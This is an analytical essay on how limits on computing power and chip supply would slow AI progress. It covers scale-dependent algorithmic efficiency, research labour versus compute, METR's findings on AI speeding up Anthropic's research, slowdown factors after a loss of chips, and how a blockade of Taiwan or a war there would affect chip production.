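The first two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Small runs get some of their benefit too, but the total gain for a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations may have been only 20-fold. More than 60 per cent of the logarithmic gain therefore appears only in larger runs. The overall gain of 3,360-fold is still well below the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold. Better data and many small improvements not tested here could explain the difference.

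### Why the rate depends on the baseline

When gains grow with scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older model researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Each new model uses more compute, but the design stays the same. The models' efficiency seems to grow 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but does not grow when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as one.

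The 63 per cent comes entirely from growth in compute. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the advantage over an LSTM rises with the 0.35 power of compute, it grows each year by

4.1<sup>0.35</sup> = 1.64

or about the measured rate. Once compute stops growing, so does the advantage. A forecaster who had treated the 63 per cent as a steady flow of new ideas would expect it to continue through a chip shortage.

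These results rely on a large extrapolation. The experiments begin at about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a millionth of the 2023 level, so a small error in how fast LSTMs improve with scale would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also looked only at pretraining and at methods introduced by 2023. They cite an estimate that the later shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

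Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on these later stages. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, performance still improved about half as fast as it did among the best models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Much recent progress therefore didn't need better pretraining. It may still have needed chips, since reinforcement learning also uses compute. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

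A smaller compute budget may also make good ideas harder to recognise, because some methods could look useless or even harmful in a small test and become valuable only at full scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, but Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because researchers with few chips might still find many of the 36 innovations but miss the one or two that account for most of the gain.

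### If developers had not been scaling

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress mostly favoured large training runs. They use a toy model to show what this could mean. The usual measure is effective compute, which they write as A × T, with T for training compute. In the toy model,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

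| A | T | Usual assumption, A × T | Toy model, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability can't exceed T<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, however good the algorithms get. If AI researchers raised A to a million, capability would stay at 10,000 until someone built more data centres. With A that high, doubling compute would quadruple capability, and halving compute would cut capability by three quarters.

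Cunningham and colleagues call this an extreme case and offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms for large training runs because they were planning large training runs. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips next year has little reason to look for methods that work well only with the number it has now. If its chip supply stopped growing, it would have a strong reason to look for them, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

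The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't show which of the two explanations is right, because all the methods they tested come from a period of rapid scaling. Kaplan's disclosure is weak evidence for the second, since it suggests that Anthropic made large gains without very large training runs. But Kaplan gave only an upper limit and did not say how compute had changed from one model to the next.

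Forecasts depend partly on how much algorithmic efficiency would still grow if compute didn't. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had used its new algorithms with only the 2025 amount of compute, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match the result, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

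On a logarithmic scale, the usual calculation overstates progress by about a third in this example. The error would be much larger for an algorithm that developers discovered years ago and have since used in runs a thousand times bigger. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would keep the error small. If so, scale dependence is only a minor obstacle to software-only acceleration. Only the companies have the measurements that would show whether he is right, and Davidson asks them to publish that data.

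### Can researchers replace experiments?

Even if an algorithm works equally well at every scale, someone has to discover it, and that research uses both researchers and chips. These two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is useful only together with the other. For example, a laboratory with a thousand brilliant researchers and one chip could test almost none of its many ideas.

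In the next table, L is research labour and X is experiment compute. Research effort is 1 when both are 1.

| Research effort | L = 10, X = 1 | L = 1,000, X = 1 | L = 1,000, X = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes: (L + X) ÷ 2 | 5.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Partial substitutes: √(L × X) | 3.2 | 32 | 22 |
| Complements: 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/X) | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed proportions: the smaller of L and X | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

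Losing half its chips barely reduces a laboratory's research effort if labour and chips are perfect substitutes and the laboratory has plenty of labour. If they are complements, a thousandfold increase in labour only doubles research effort, and losing half the chips cancels the whole gain.

The AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as much top-level research labour would make algorithmic progress only 25 times as fast if compute stayed the same. This is close to the second row of the table. In formulas of the form L<sup>w</sup> × X<sup>1−w</sup>, it implies a labour weight w of 0.47. Kwa's model allows a weight of at most about 0.35, which gives an 11-fold speed-up. Whitfill and colleagues used 0.67 in their appendix, which gives about 100-fold. All of these figures are extrapolations far beyond the evidence, because no company has ever increased its research staff a thousandfold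 while keeping its chips the same.

A 25-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into two weeks, but it wouldn't last unless the AI researchers kept improving, because new ideas get harder to find. If β, which measures how quickly they get harder to find in the equation used earlier, is 0.5, progress returns to its original pace after efficiency has risen 25<sup>2</sup>, or 625-fold. If β is 0.9, this happens after a 36-fold rise.

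There is little direct evidence on how well researchers and chips can substitute for each other. An earlier attempt to estimate this used changes in their relative cost, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams extra labour or extra compute and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

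### AI researchers run on chips too

A human researcher can keep working when the data centre is full, but an AI researcher can't. This changes what a chip shortage does once AI performs most of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

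Halving a company's chips reduces progress by 27 per cent if humans supply all the labour. If AI supplies all of it and the company halves both its experiments and the number of AI copies it runs, progress falls by 50 per cent. AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments only if the company has chips to run it on.

AI coding and experiments already compete for research compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They know of no public figures for how much any company spends on AI coding compared with experiments.

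Better algorithms could relieve both shortages. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given quality, and running models more efficiently can supply more AI workers. But better algorithms don't make room for more experiments if each one has to use as much compute as the largest training run.

A shortage would also interrupt the economic loop, in which income from AI pays for more chips. Any acceleration would then have to come from the software loop alone.

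### How strong the software loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop can sustain its own acceleration with staff and chips held constant. They multiply three quantities, and the result has to be greater than 1:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. If both have been growing 3-fold a year, this is 1.
2. How many points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score of AI ability, a model gains from better algorithms. They estimate 6.5 points for each unit of growth on a natural logarithmic scale.
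3. How much one more point on the index raises research effort.

The third quantity has to be at least 15 per cent, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

For an estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at

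4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09

or 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers very probably overestimated the effect. Labour is also only one part of research effort. With the weight of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, the figure drops to about 5 per cent.

However, this conclusion is sensitive to the efficiency estimate, and the calculation uses the old rate of 3-fold a year. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year while research effort still grows 3-fold, the first quantity rises to 1.63 and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. If efficiency grows 10-fold, the threshold falls to 7 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, as would Davidson's correction for scale. OpenAI's use of AI for coding suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than 3-fold a year.

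An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If AI had no effect during the first 8 points and all of the fourfold improvement came during the last 8, the average over those last 8 would be 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be increasing, so their estimate is better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 than about 2027.

### The evidence for acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published two months later, is the most direct evidence that the software loop is getting stronger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated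 progress due to AI". Cotra thinks it has already reached that threshold, and notes that a simple extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

AI's research judgement has also improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. An AI with better judgement wastes fewer experiments, which is one way to make progress without more chips.

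However, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is quite uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI labour, in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published its assessment. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. The best models aren't improving at four times the old rate, as they should be if AI labour had since added a second doubling.

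Ho and colleagues found the first of these jumps in their own data. From April 2024, the best models gained 0.69 units of capability a year, up from 0.35. A one-off gain like this would not be self-reinforcing. The explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

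### The evidence for a bottleneck

Tadepalli objects that Anthropic's research compute probably grew along with its use of AI. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. When Tadepalli assumes that compute grew, AI's estimated share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to less than half. If so, limits on research compute could slow progress considerably.

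An experiment by METR suggests that AI labour alone quickly runs into diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers had already spent a long time improving. For human contributors, each 1 per cent speedup cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The result comes from a single run on one narrow problem, and newer models might get further.

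AI may also be much better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, training would only become twice as efficient. Progress would speed up, then slow down as AI ran out of improvements to make to the first half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect it in areas where checking a result takes little compute, such as making existing code run faster. Finding a new architecture, by contrast, requires large training runs to test each candidate.

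METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, but that is only weak evidence against one appearing later. In the complements row of the earlier table, 1 per cent more labour initially raises research effort by 0.5 per cent, but by only 0.09 per cent after labour has grown tenfold. With partial substitutes, the same 1 per cent adds 0.5 per cent in both cases. A company would therefore see similar gains under either formula at first, and would learn which was right only after AI labour had become plentiful compared with its chips.

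## How much delay a sudden loss of computing power causes

A developer that lost nine tenths of its chips overnight would still have its best model, the algorithms it had found and the staff who know how to use them. But it could do only a tenth as much training each month and run only a tenth as many experiments and AI researchers. By contrast, if compute grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, as in the earlier 1,000x example, it takes almost four years to fall to a tenth of its expected level.

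### Stocks and flows

The formula E = C × A multiplies training compute (C) by algorithmic efficiency (A). Models such as the AI Futures Model and *GATE* have usually defined C as all the training compute used so far, a total that can grow but not shrink. A loss of chips reduces the number of training operations a developer performs each year, which the formula doesn't include.

Suppose a developer has used 1,000 units of training compute at an algorithmic efficiency of 1, and would normally add another 1,000 units over the next year. It loses 90 per cent of its chips, so it adds only 100 units. Over the same year, efficiency rises steadily from 1 to 2. A forecaster could calculate the developer's effective compute at the end of the year in three ways.

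| Treatment of the loss | Calculation | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the stock by ten | (100 + 100) × 2 | 400 |
| Keep the stock and multiply by the new efficiency | (1,000 + 100) × 2 | 2,200 |
| Count each operation at the efficiency of its time | 1,000 + 100 × 1.5 | 1,150 |

Dividing the stock overestimates the damage, because it leaves the developer with less effective compute than before the loss, as if the developer had to delete its best model and retrain it on the smaller budget. Multiplying the whole stock by the new efficiency underestimates the damage, because it applies new algorithms to training runs that ended before those algorithms were discovered. A developer benefits from a better algorithm only by training with it, and after the loss it has few chips left for training.

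The last row avoids both errors by treating training as a flow:

yearly increase in E = T × A

where T is the number of training operations performed in a year. Without the loss, the developer would have gained 1,500 units of effective compute. With it, the gain is 150.

The flow equation treats all of a company's training as one run that never ends. But companies sometimes start again from scratch, for example to use a new architecture, and repeating the same training with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long. A sudden loss of chips would therefore probably slow a company somewhat more than the equation predicts.

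### Deriving the slowdown factor

The slowdown factor, N, is how many times longer a stretch of AI progress takes after a cut in compute. The calculation compares two companies that have just reached the same milestone. The larger one keeps all its chips, while the smaller one keeps only 1/k of its chips, so k is 10 if it loses 90 per cent. Neither gets more chips afterwards.

Algorithms improve as in Kwa's equation:

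growth rate of A = R ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

Research effort, R, is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, so dividing compute by k divides research effort by k<sup>λ</sup>. The cut reduces training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion.

The rate of AI progress is the growth rate of effective compute, T × A ÷ E. It falls k-fold at the moment of the cut, because T does. Then it partly recovers. While efficiency grows faster than effective compute, each new year of training adds proportionally more than the last, and progress speeds up until both grow at the same rate. From then on, the two companies can be compared whenever they have the same effective compute:

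1. The smaller company makes progress N times more slowly, so its T × A ÷ E is N times lower. Its T is k times lower and its E is the same, so its algorithms must be k ÷ N times as efficient.
2. Better algorithms are harder to improve. This slows the smaller company's research by a factor of (k ÷ N)<sup>β</sup>, in addition to the factor of k<sup>λ</sup> from its lower research effort.
3. Effective compute and efficiency grow at the same rate, so these two factors together must equal N:

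N = k<sup>λ</sup> × (k ÷ N)<sup>β</sup>

Solving for N gives

N = k<sup>(β + λ) ÷ (1 + β)</sup>

If 90 per cent of the chips are lost (k = 10), β is 1 and λ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.75 and N is 5.6, so progress that would have taken one year takes about 5.6 years. If only half the chips are lost, N is 1.7.

This result is easy to check when β is 1 and research effort stays constant, because efficiency then rises by the same amount, R, every year. If we ignore the starting levels, efficiency reaches R × t after t years, and training has added T × R × t<sup>2</sup> ÷ 2 to effective compute. The cut divides T by 10 and R by the square root of 10, which lowers T × R about 32-fold. Reaching the same total therefore requires t<sup>2</sup> to be about 32 times as large, which makes t about 5.6 times as large.

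If improvements barely get harder to find (β near 0), only the loss of research effort matters, and N is 3.2. If the difficulty rises extremely quickly, better algorithms can't make up for any of the lost training, and N approaches the full factor of 10. N is also 10 if research effort falls in proportion to compute (λ = 1), whatever the value of β.

### How uncertain the factor is

When the AI Futures Model treats training as a flow, its simulations of a tenfold cut in computing power give a median slowdown factor of about 6, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The formula gives almost the same range for plausible values of β and λ.

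| Slowdown after a tenfold cut | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| β = 1 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| β = 2 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The simulations agree with the derivation, which shows that the derivation's approximations are reasonable. But both use the same equations for training and software progress, so the agreement doesn't test whether AI research really works this way.

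Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. If the same research effort has produced faster improvement, the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising more slowly, so β is lower. If research effort has doubled each year, for example, efficiency growth of 3-fold a year implies a β of 0.63 and, with λ at 0.5, a slowdown factor of 4.9. Efficiency growth of 10-fold a year implies a β of 0.30 and a factor of 4.1. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes a developer somewhat less vulnerable to losing chips.

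The other important input is λ, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. The researchers' answers suggest that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, which makes λ about 0.4. This estimate applies only to a small change under today's conditions. Once AI supplies plenty of labour, research depends more heavily on experiments, so λ rises and a cut in compute reduces research effort more. In the simulations, the median factor is about 5 for a cut two years before the Automated Coder, and slightly higher for a cut during the rapid progress that follows it.

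Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) applies the same calculation to gains in compute. If losing nine tenths of its compute slows a developer about fivefold, having ten times as much should speed it up about fivefold. In the *Plan A* scenario, governments pause software progress around 2030 but let companies keep adding chips, so the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. A period of rapid AI self-improvement that would have lasted a year in 2030 could then take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. These figures assume that λ stays the same as compute grows by four orders of magnitude, but the simulations tested a change of only one order of magnitude.

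### Partial cuts and short ones

A developer can also lose research compute without losing any chips, if a rule makes it use them for something else. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposed 15 per cent cap with a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on making AI more capable. The cap would cut that company's research compute by a factor of 4.3, and the formula with β at 1 and λ at 0.5 gives a slowdown factor of 3. At that rate, their estimated one-year delay would mean that six months of progress takes a year and a half. This comparison is approximate because their company would keep buying chips.

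A constant slowdown factor adds more time to the early stages of AI development than to the later ones, because progress normally accelerates. If the first half of the climb to superintelligence would normally take nine months and the second half three, a sixfold slowdown adds 45 months to the first half and 15 to the second. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) treats this as a drawback of limiting research to a fixed share of compute, because most of the time gained comes at lower capability levels, when AI is less dangerous and less able to help with safety research. Making companies do their research with older models adds more of the delay at higher capability levels. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a compute cap slows progress immediately and a deployment lag works over the longer term, so the best policy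 would combine them.

A training delay at Anthropic is a small real example of a temporary cut. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

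The flow equation explains most of why the estimate is so low. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, six weeks of missed training leaves the company short by about 30 per cent of today's effective compute. A year later, the company has almost ten times as much as today, so the shortfall is only 3 per cent of the total, which it makes up in about five days at that growth rate. A dangerous capability only six months away would come about 16 days late, because there would be less time for later training to outweigh the loss. Anthropic also stopped only one kind of training and continued the rest of its research, so the delay should be shorter than in this calculation.

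*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is talking about when the next model will arrive, while Lifland is forecasting a more distant level of capability. A company can lose its place for a few weeks without much effect on when anyone builds dangerous AI. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Although this wait is shorter than the pretraining delay, it applies to every new model.

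### Losing chips or losing production

The slowdown factor assumes that nobody replaces the missing chips. In a real loss, chip factories might keep working, or they might stop while existing data centres keep running. Dean's supply forecast, which shows how different these cases are, implies a stock of 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Another 60 million would be produced in 2027, and output would grow 2.23-fold a year after that. For a loss at the end of 2026, the table gives the remaining compute as a percentage of what the world would otherwise have had.

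| What is lost | Immediately | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of installed chips | 10 | 62 | 84 | 93 |
| 90 per cent of new production | 100 | 48 | 26 | 17 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Losing installed chips has its largest effect at first, but the next year's production alone is larger than the entire stock lost. A loss of chip production has no immediate effect but puts the world further behind every year.

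Simulations that combine Dean's forecast with the AI Futures Project's equations for software progress set a level of effective compute for each milestone. They then remove some of a country's chips or future supply and measure how much later its leading developer reaches each level. Losing between half and 90 per cent of installed chips barely delays superintelligence. Losing more than 90 per cent of new production for several years can delay it almost ten times as long. The delay is longest when the production loss happens early. It is small close to superintelligence, because the developer has already installed most of the chips it needs.

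Losing both doesn't increase the maximum delay much, but the delay stays large for longer, because a developer without its old chips depends more on new ones. A country that also kept losing most of its new chips after installing them would have the longest delay.

Overall, the simulations suggest a delay of roughly one to five years. A loss in the last year before superintelligence never delays it by more than three years. In a more extreme case, chip production collapses and the leading developer also loses 90 per cent of its present and future compute. This delays superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it happens early, but by only about six months if superintelligence has almost finished training.

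### Pooling what is left

A government could respond to the loss by giving most of the country's remaining chips to one developer. In the simulations, the leading company receives 90 per cent of these chips and of all later additions, and uses them all for AI research. This almost cancels the delay when a country loses both chips and production.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer uses 20, of which 37 per cent serve customers and the other 12.6 units go to research. The country then loses 80 per cent of its chips and pools most of the rest, giving the developer 18 of the remaining 20 units. The developer spends all 18 on research, so it has more research compute than before the loss. In this example, the country would have to lose more than 86 per cent of its chips before the developer had less research compute than it started with. If chip production stops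 but all the existing chips survive, pooling them can bring superintelligence forward.

Part of the large benefit from pooling has nothing to do with the loss, because the simulations compare a country that pools its chips afterwards with one that never does. A government worried about losing the race could pool its chips even without a loss, and compared with that case, the loss would still cause a long delay. Pooling would also leave the other developers with almost no chips, and the leading one would give up its income from customers just when it needed to pay for replacements. In the simulations, the transfer happens in the same month as the loss, which seems optimistic for chips that belong to many companies and are already running other work.

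### Which assumptions the delay depends on

Losing installed chips has a small effect only if supply grows fast. If production stayed at Dean's 2026 level of 25 million H100-equivalents a year, a 90 per cent loss of installed chips would leave the world with only 43 per cent of its expected compute after one year and 67 per cent after three. Losing production would matter less than it does when supply grows fast, because there would be less growth to miss. After three years, the world would have 43 per cent of its expected compute, compared with 17 per cent under fast growth.

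So far, supply has grown at least as fast as Dean expected, but that forecast was for ordinary times and may not hold after a major loss. The simulations assume that countries keep building data centres as planned. If the chips were lost in an attack, investors might refuse to fund new sites and insurers might refuse to cover them, so replacement would depend on governments. The delay could then be much longer than in the simulations.

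Continued gains in algorithmic efficiency shorten the delay from lost production. In the earlier 1,000x example, the milestone took 2.3 years. It takes 3.8 years if compute stops growing but efficiency improves as before, a delay of about a year and a half. If efficiency improves only half as fast, it takes 7.7 years, a delay of more than five. The longer delay is plausible because a freeze in compute would also slow software research. A simplified calculation with the AI Futures Model's parameters attributes about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort to experiment compute. In that calculation, which leaves out automation by AI, freezing experiment compute would cut software progress to about half its normal rate, averaged over the first 12 years. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, where time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute, a permanent freeze would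 eventually almost stop progress.

How much a permanent freeze in training and experiment compute delays AI depends heavily on when it starts. With Kokotajlo's settings, an earlier version of the AI Futures Model forecast the Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 moved the Automated Coder to 2039, a longer delay than in any of the lost-production simulations. Stopping it at the start of 2029 moved the Automated Coder only to March 2031, a delay of about a year, but still lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence to four years.

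Under the forecasters' November dates, a loss of chip production in 2027 would come late in the forecast timeline. If fabs stopped in January, chip deliveries would stay normal until late April, so a Superhuman AI Researcher due that summer would hardly be delayed. Progress from there to superintelligence could still take much longer than it would have otherwise.

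## What a conflict over Taiwan would do to chip supply

A long halt in chip production delays AI more than the loss of most existing chips, and Taiwan is the only place where a single event could cause such a halt. TSMC makes its newest chips there and ships chips from its American fab to Taiwan for packaging.

### How much of the industry is in Taiwan

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Taiwan makes 97 per cent of high-end chips, and called this a strategic vulnerability (Hsu, *US Treasury secretary singles out Taiwan*, 2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 per cent. The two figures probably cover different sets of chips.

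TSMC still makes all the wafers for its newest processes, 3nm and 2nm, in Taiwan. Its first 3nm fabs elsewhere will open in Arizona in 2027 and Japan in 2028. According to Zhang's account of the October earnings call, the two processes brought in 41 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's Rubin chip needs 3nm, so losing Taiwan would stop its production.

Packaging is just as concentrated in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) says that TSMC does nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging there. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that other packaging companies will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, on top of TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000. But some of the biggest, such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision, are Taiwanese too.

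### What Arizona can finish

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, and TrendForce reports that TSMC expects the site's output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026. In July, the fab made some of the first American GB300 chips, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell, and TSMC then flew them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, found that every Blackwell die from Arizona was sent to Taiwan for packaging.

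The table combines dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the October call.

| Arizona plant | Makes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4nm chips | in volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3nm chips | installing equipment, production from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2nm and later chips | equipment due in September 2027, production by the end of the decade |
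| Fourth fab | not specified | preparing the site as of July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | not specified | construction began on 4 December 2026, no production date |
| First packaging plant | finished accelerators | early construction, no production date |

Without Taiwan, the first fab could therefore keep making dies for Nvidia, but they would pile up until someone could package them. TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June to expand packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Until those lines are running, the United States can't make many of its own AI accelerators, even with an advanced fab.

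TSMC's capacity in Arizona is also small compared with its capacity in Taiwan. The company expects the whole Arizona campus to make tens of thousands of wafers a month, while its target for 3nm wafers alone is 165,000 a month, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). The fab also serves other customers and is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year. In an emergency, the US government could try to redirect that capacity to AI companies, but it would still need somewhere to package the chips.

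The Trump administration wants American fabs to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan has called that shift of capacity impossible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says the Arizona plants are unlikely to make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage.

Samsung and Intel also make advanced logic chips, but they probably couldn't replace much of Taiwan's output quickly. AI chip designers have been short of TSMC wafers for months, and they would probably be using Samsung or Intel already if either had a lot of suitable spare capacity. To switch, designers would also have to adapt their chips to a different manufacturing process. Even on a new TSMC line, a customer has to test its design before TSMC can ship chips made there.

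Intel might help sooner with packaging. According to Statementdog's summary of the July earnings call, *TSMC 2026 Q2 earnings call transcript*, an analyst asked about competition from Intel's EMIB-T packaging, and TSMC replied that packaging was still scarce and that more suppliers would help it sell wafers. In a crisis, Intel could perhaps package some of the dies made in Arizona, though probably not as many as Taiwan can.

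### A quarantine or blockade

In a quarantine, China would use ships to inspect traffic to Taiwan and would decide what to let through. In a blockade, the Chinese military would stop nearly all of it. The fabs would survive either, but TSMC could have trouble exporting finished chips or importing fuel, materials and spare parts. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 per cent of its electricity from gas, which arrives by ship, and TSMC used about 8 per cent of the island's electricity in 2024.

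China could also apply pressure without ships, by restricting mineral exports. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chipmaking. The Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. TSMC kept expanding, so the restriction alone did little harm.

If the fabs shut down, deliveries would continue normally for almost four months, as long as packaging plants kept working and shipping. A blockade would trap chips at every stage of production. Customers would receive only what had already left the island, so shortages would begin within weeks.

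How many chips the world would lose in a blockade of Taiwan depends on whether TSMC's fabs could keep running. If they could operate throughout a six-month blockade, TSMC could stockpile chips and ship them afterwards, so developers would still get them, but late. If the fabs had to shut down, the first new chips would ship about 16 weeks after the blockade ended, so developers would wait almost ten months in total.

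In a conflict over Taiwan, the United States would lose more new compute than China, because its companies buy far more Taiwanese chips. China would lose some too. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Nvidia H200 chips the US government has cleared for Chinese buyers are assembled in Taiwan and pass through the United States before reaching China. Even if China blockaded Taiwan and let only its own ships through, it couldn't get these chips, because Washington would almost certainly stop the sale. A short blockade would barely change the ratio of US to Chinese compute, because both countries would keep the chips they already had.

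### A war that destroys the fabs

If a war destroyed the fabs, the same shortage would last for years. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

The two estimates measure different things. Catching up with TSMC could mean matching its best process, which a rival might do in one fab while the world was still short of chips. The 15-year estimate is about volume. It assumes the world would have to replace the factories, their tools and the engineers' experience, all of which are hard to rebuild without Taiwan.

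The table gives the world's AI compute as a percentage of what it would have been without the disruption, based on Dean's supply forecast. The calculation assumes that the disruption begins at the end of 2026 and, for simplicity, that all new AI chips come from Taiwan.

| Disruption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
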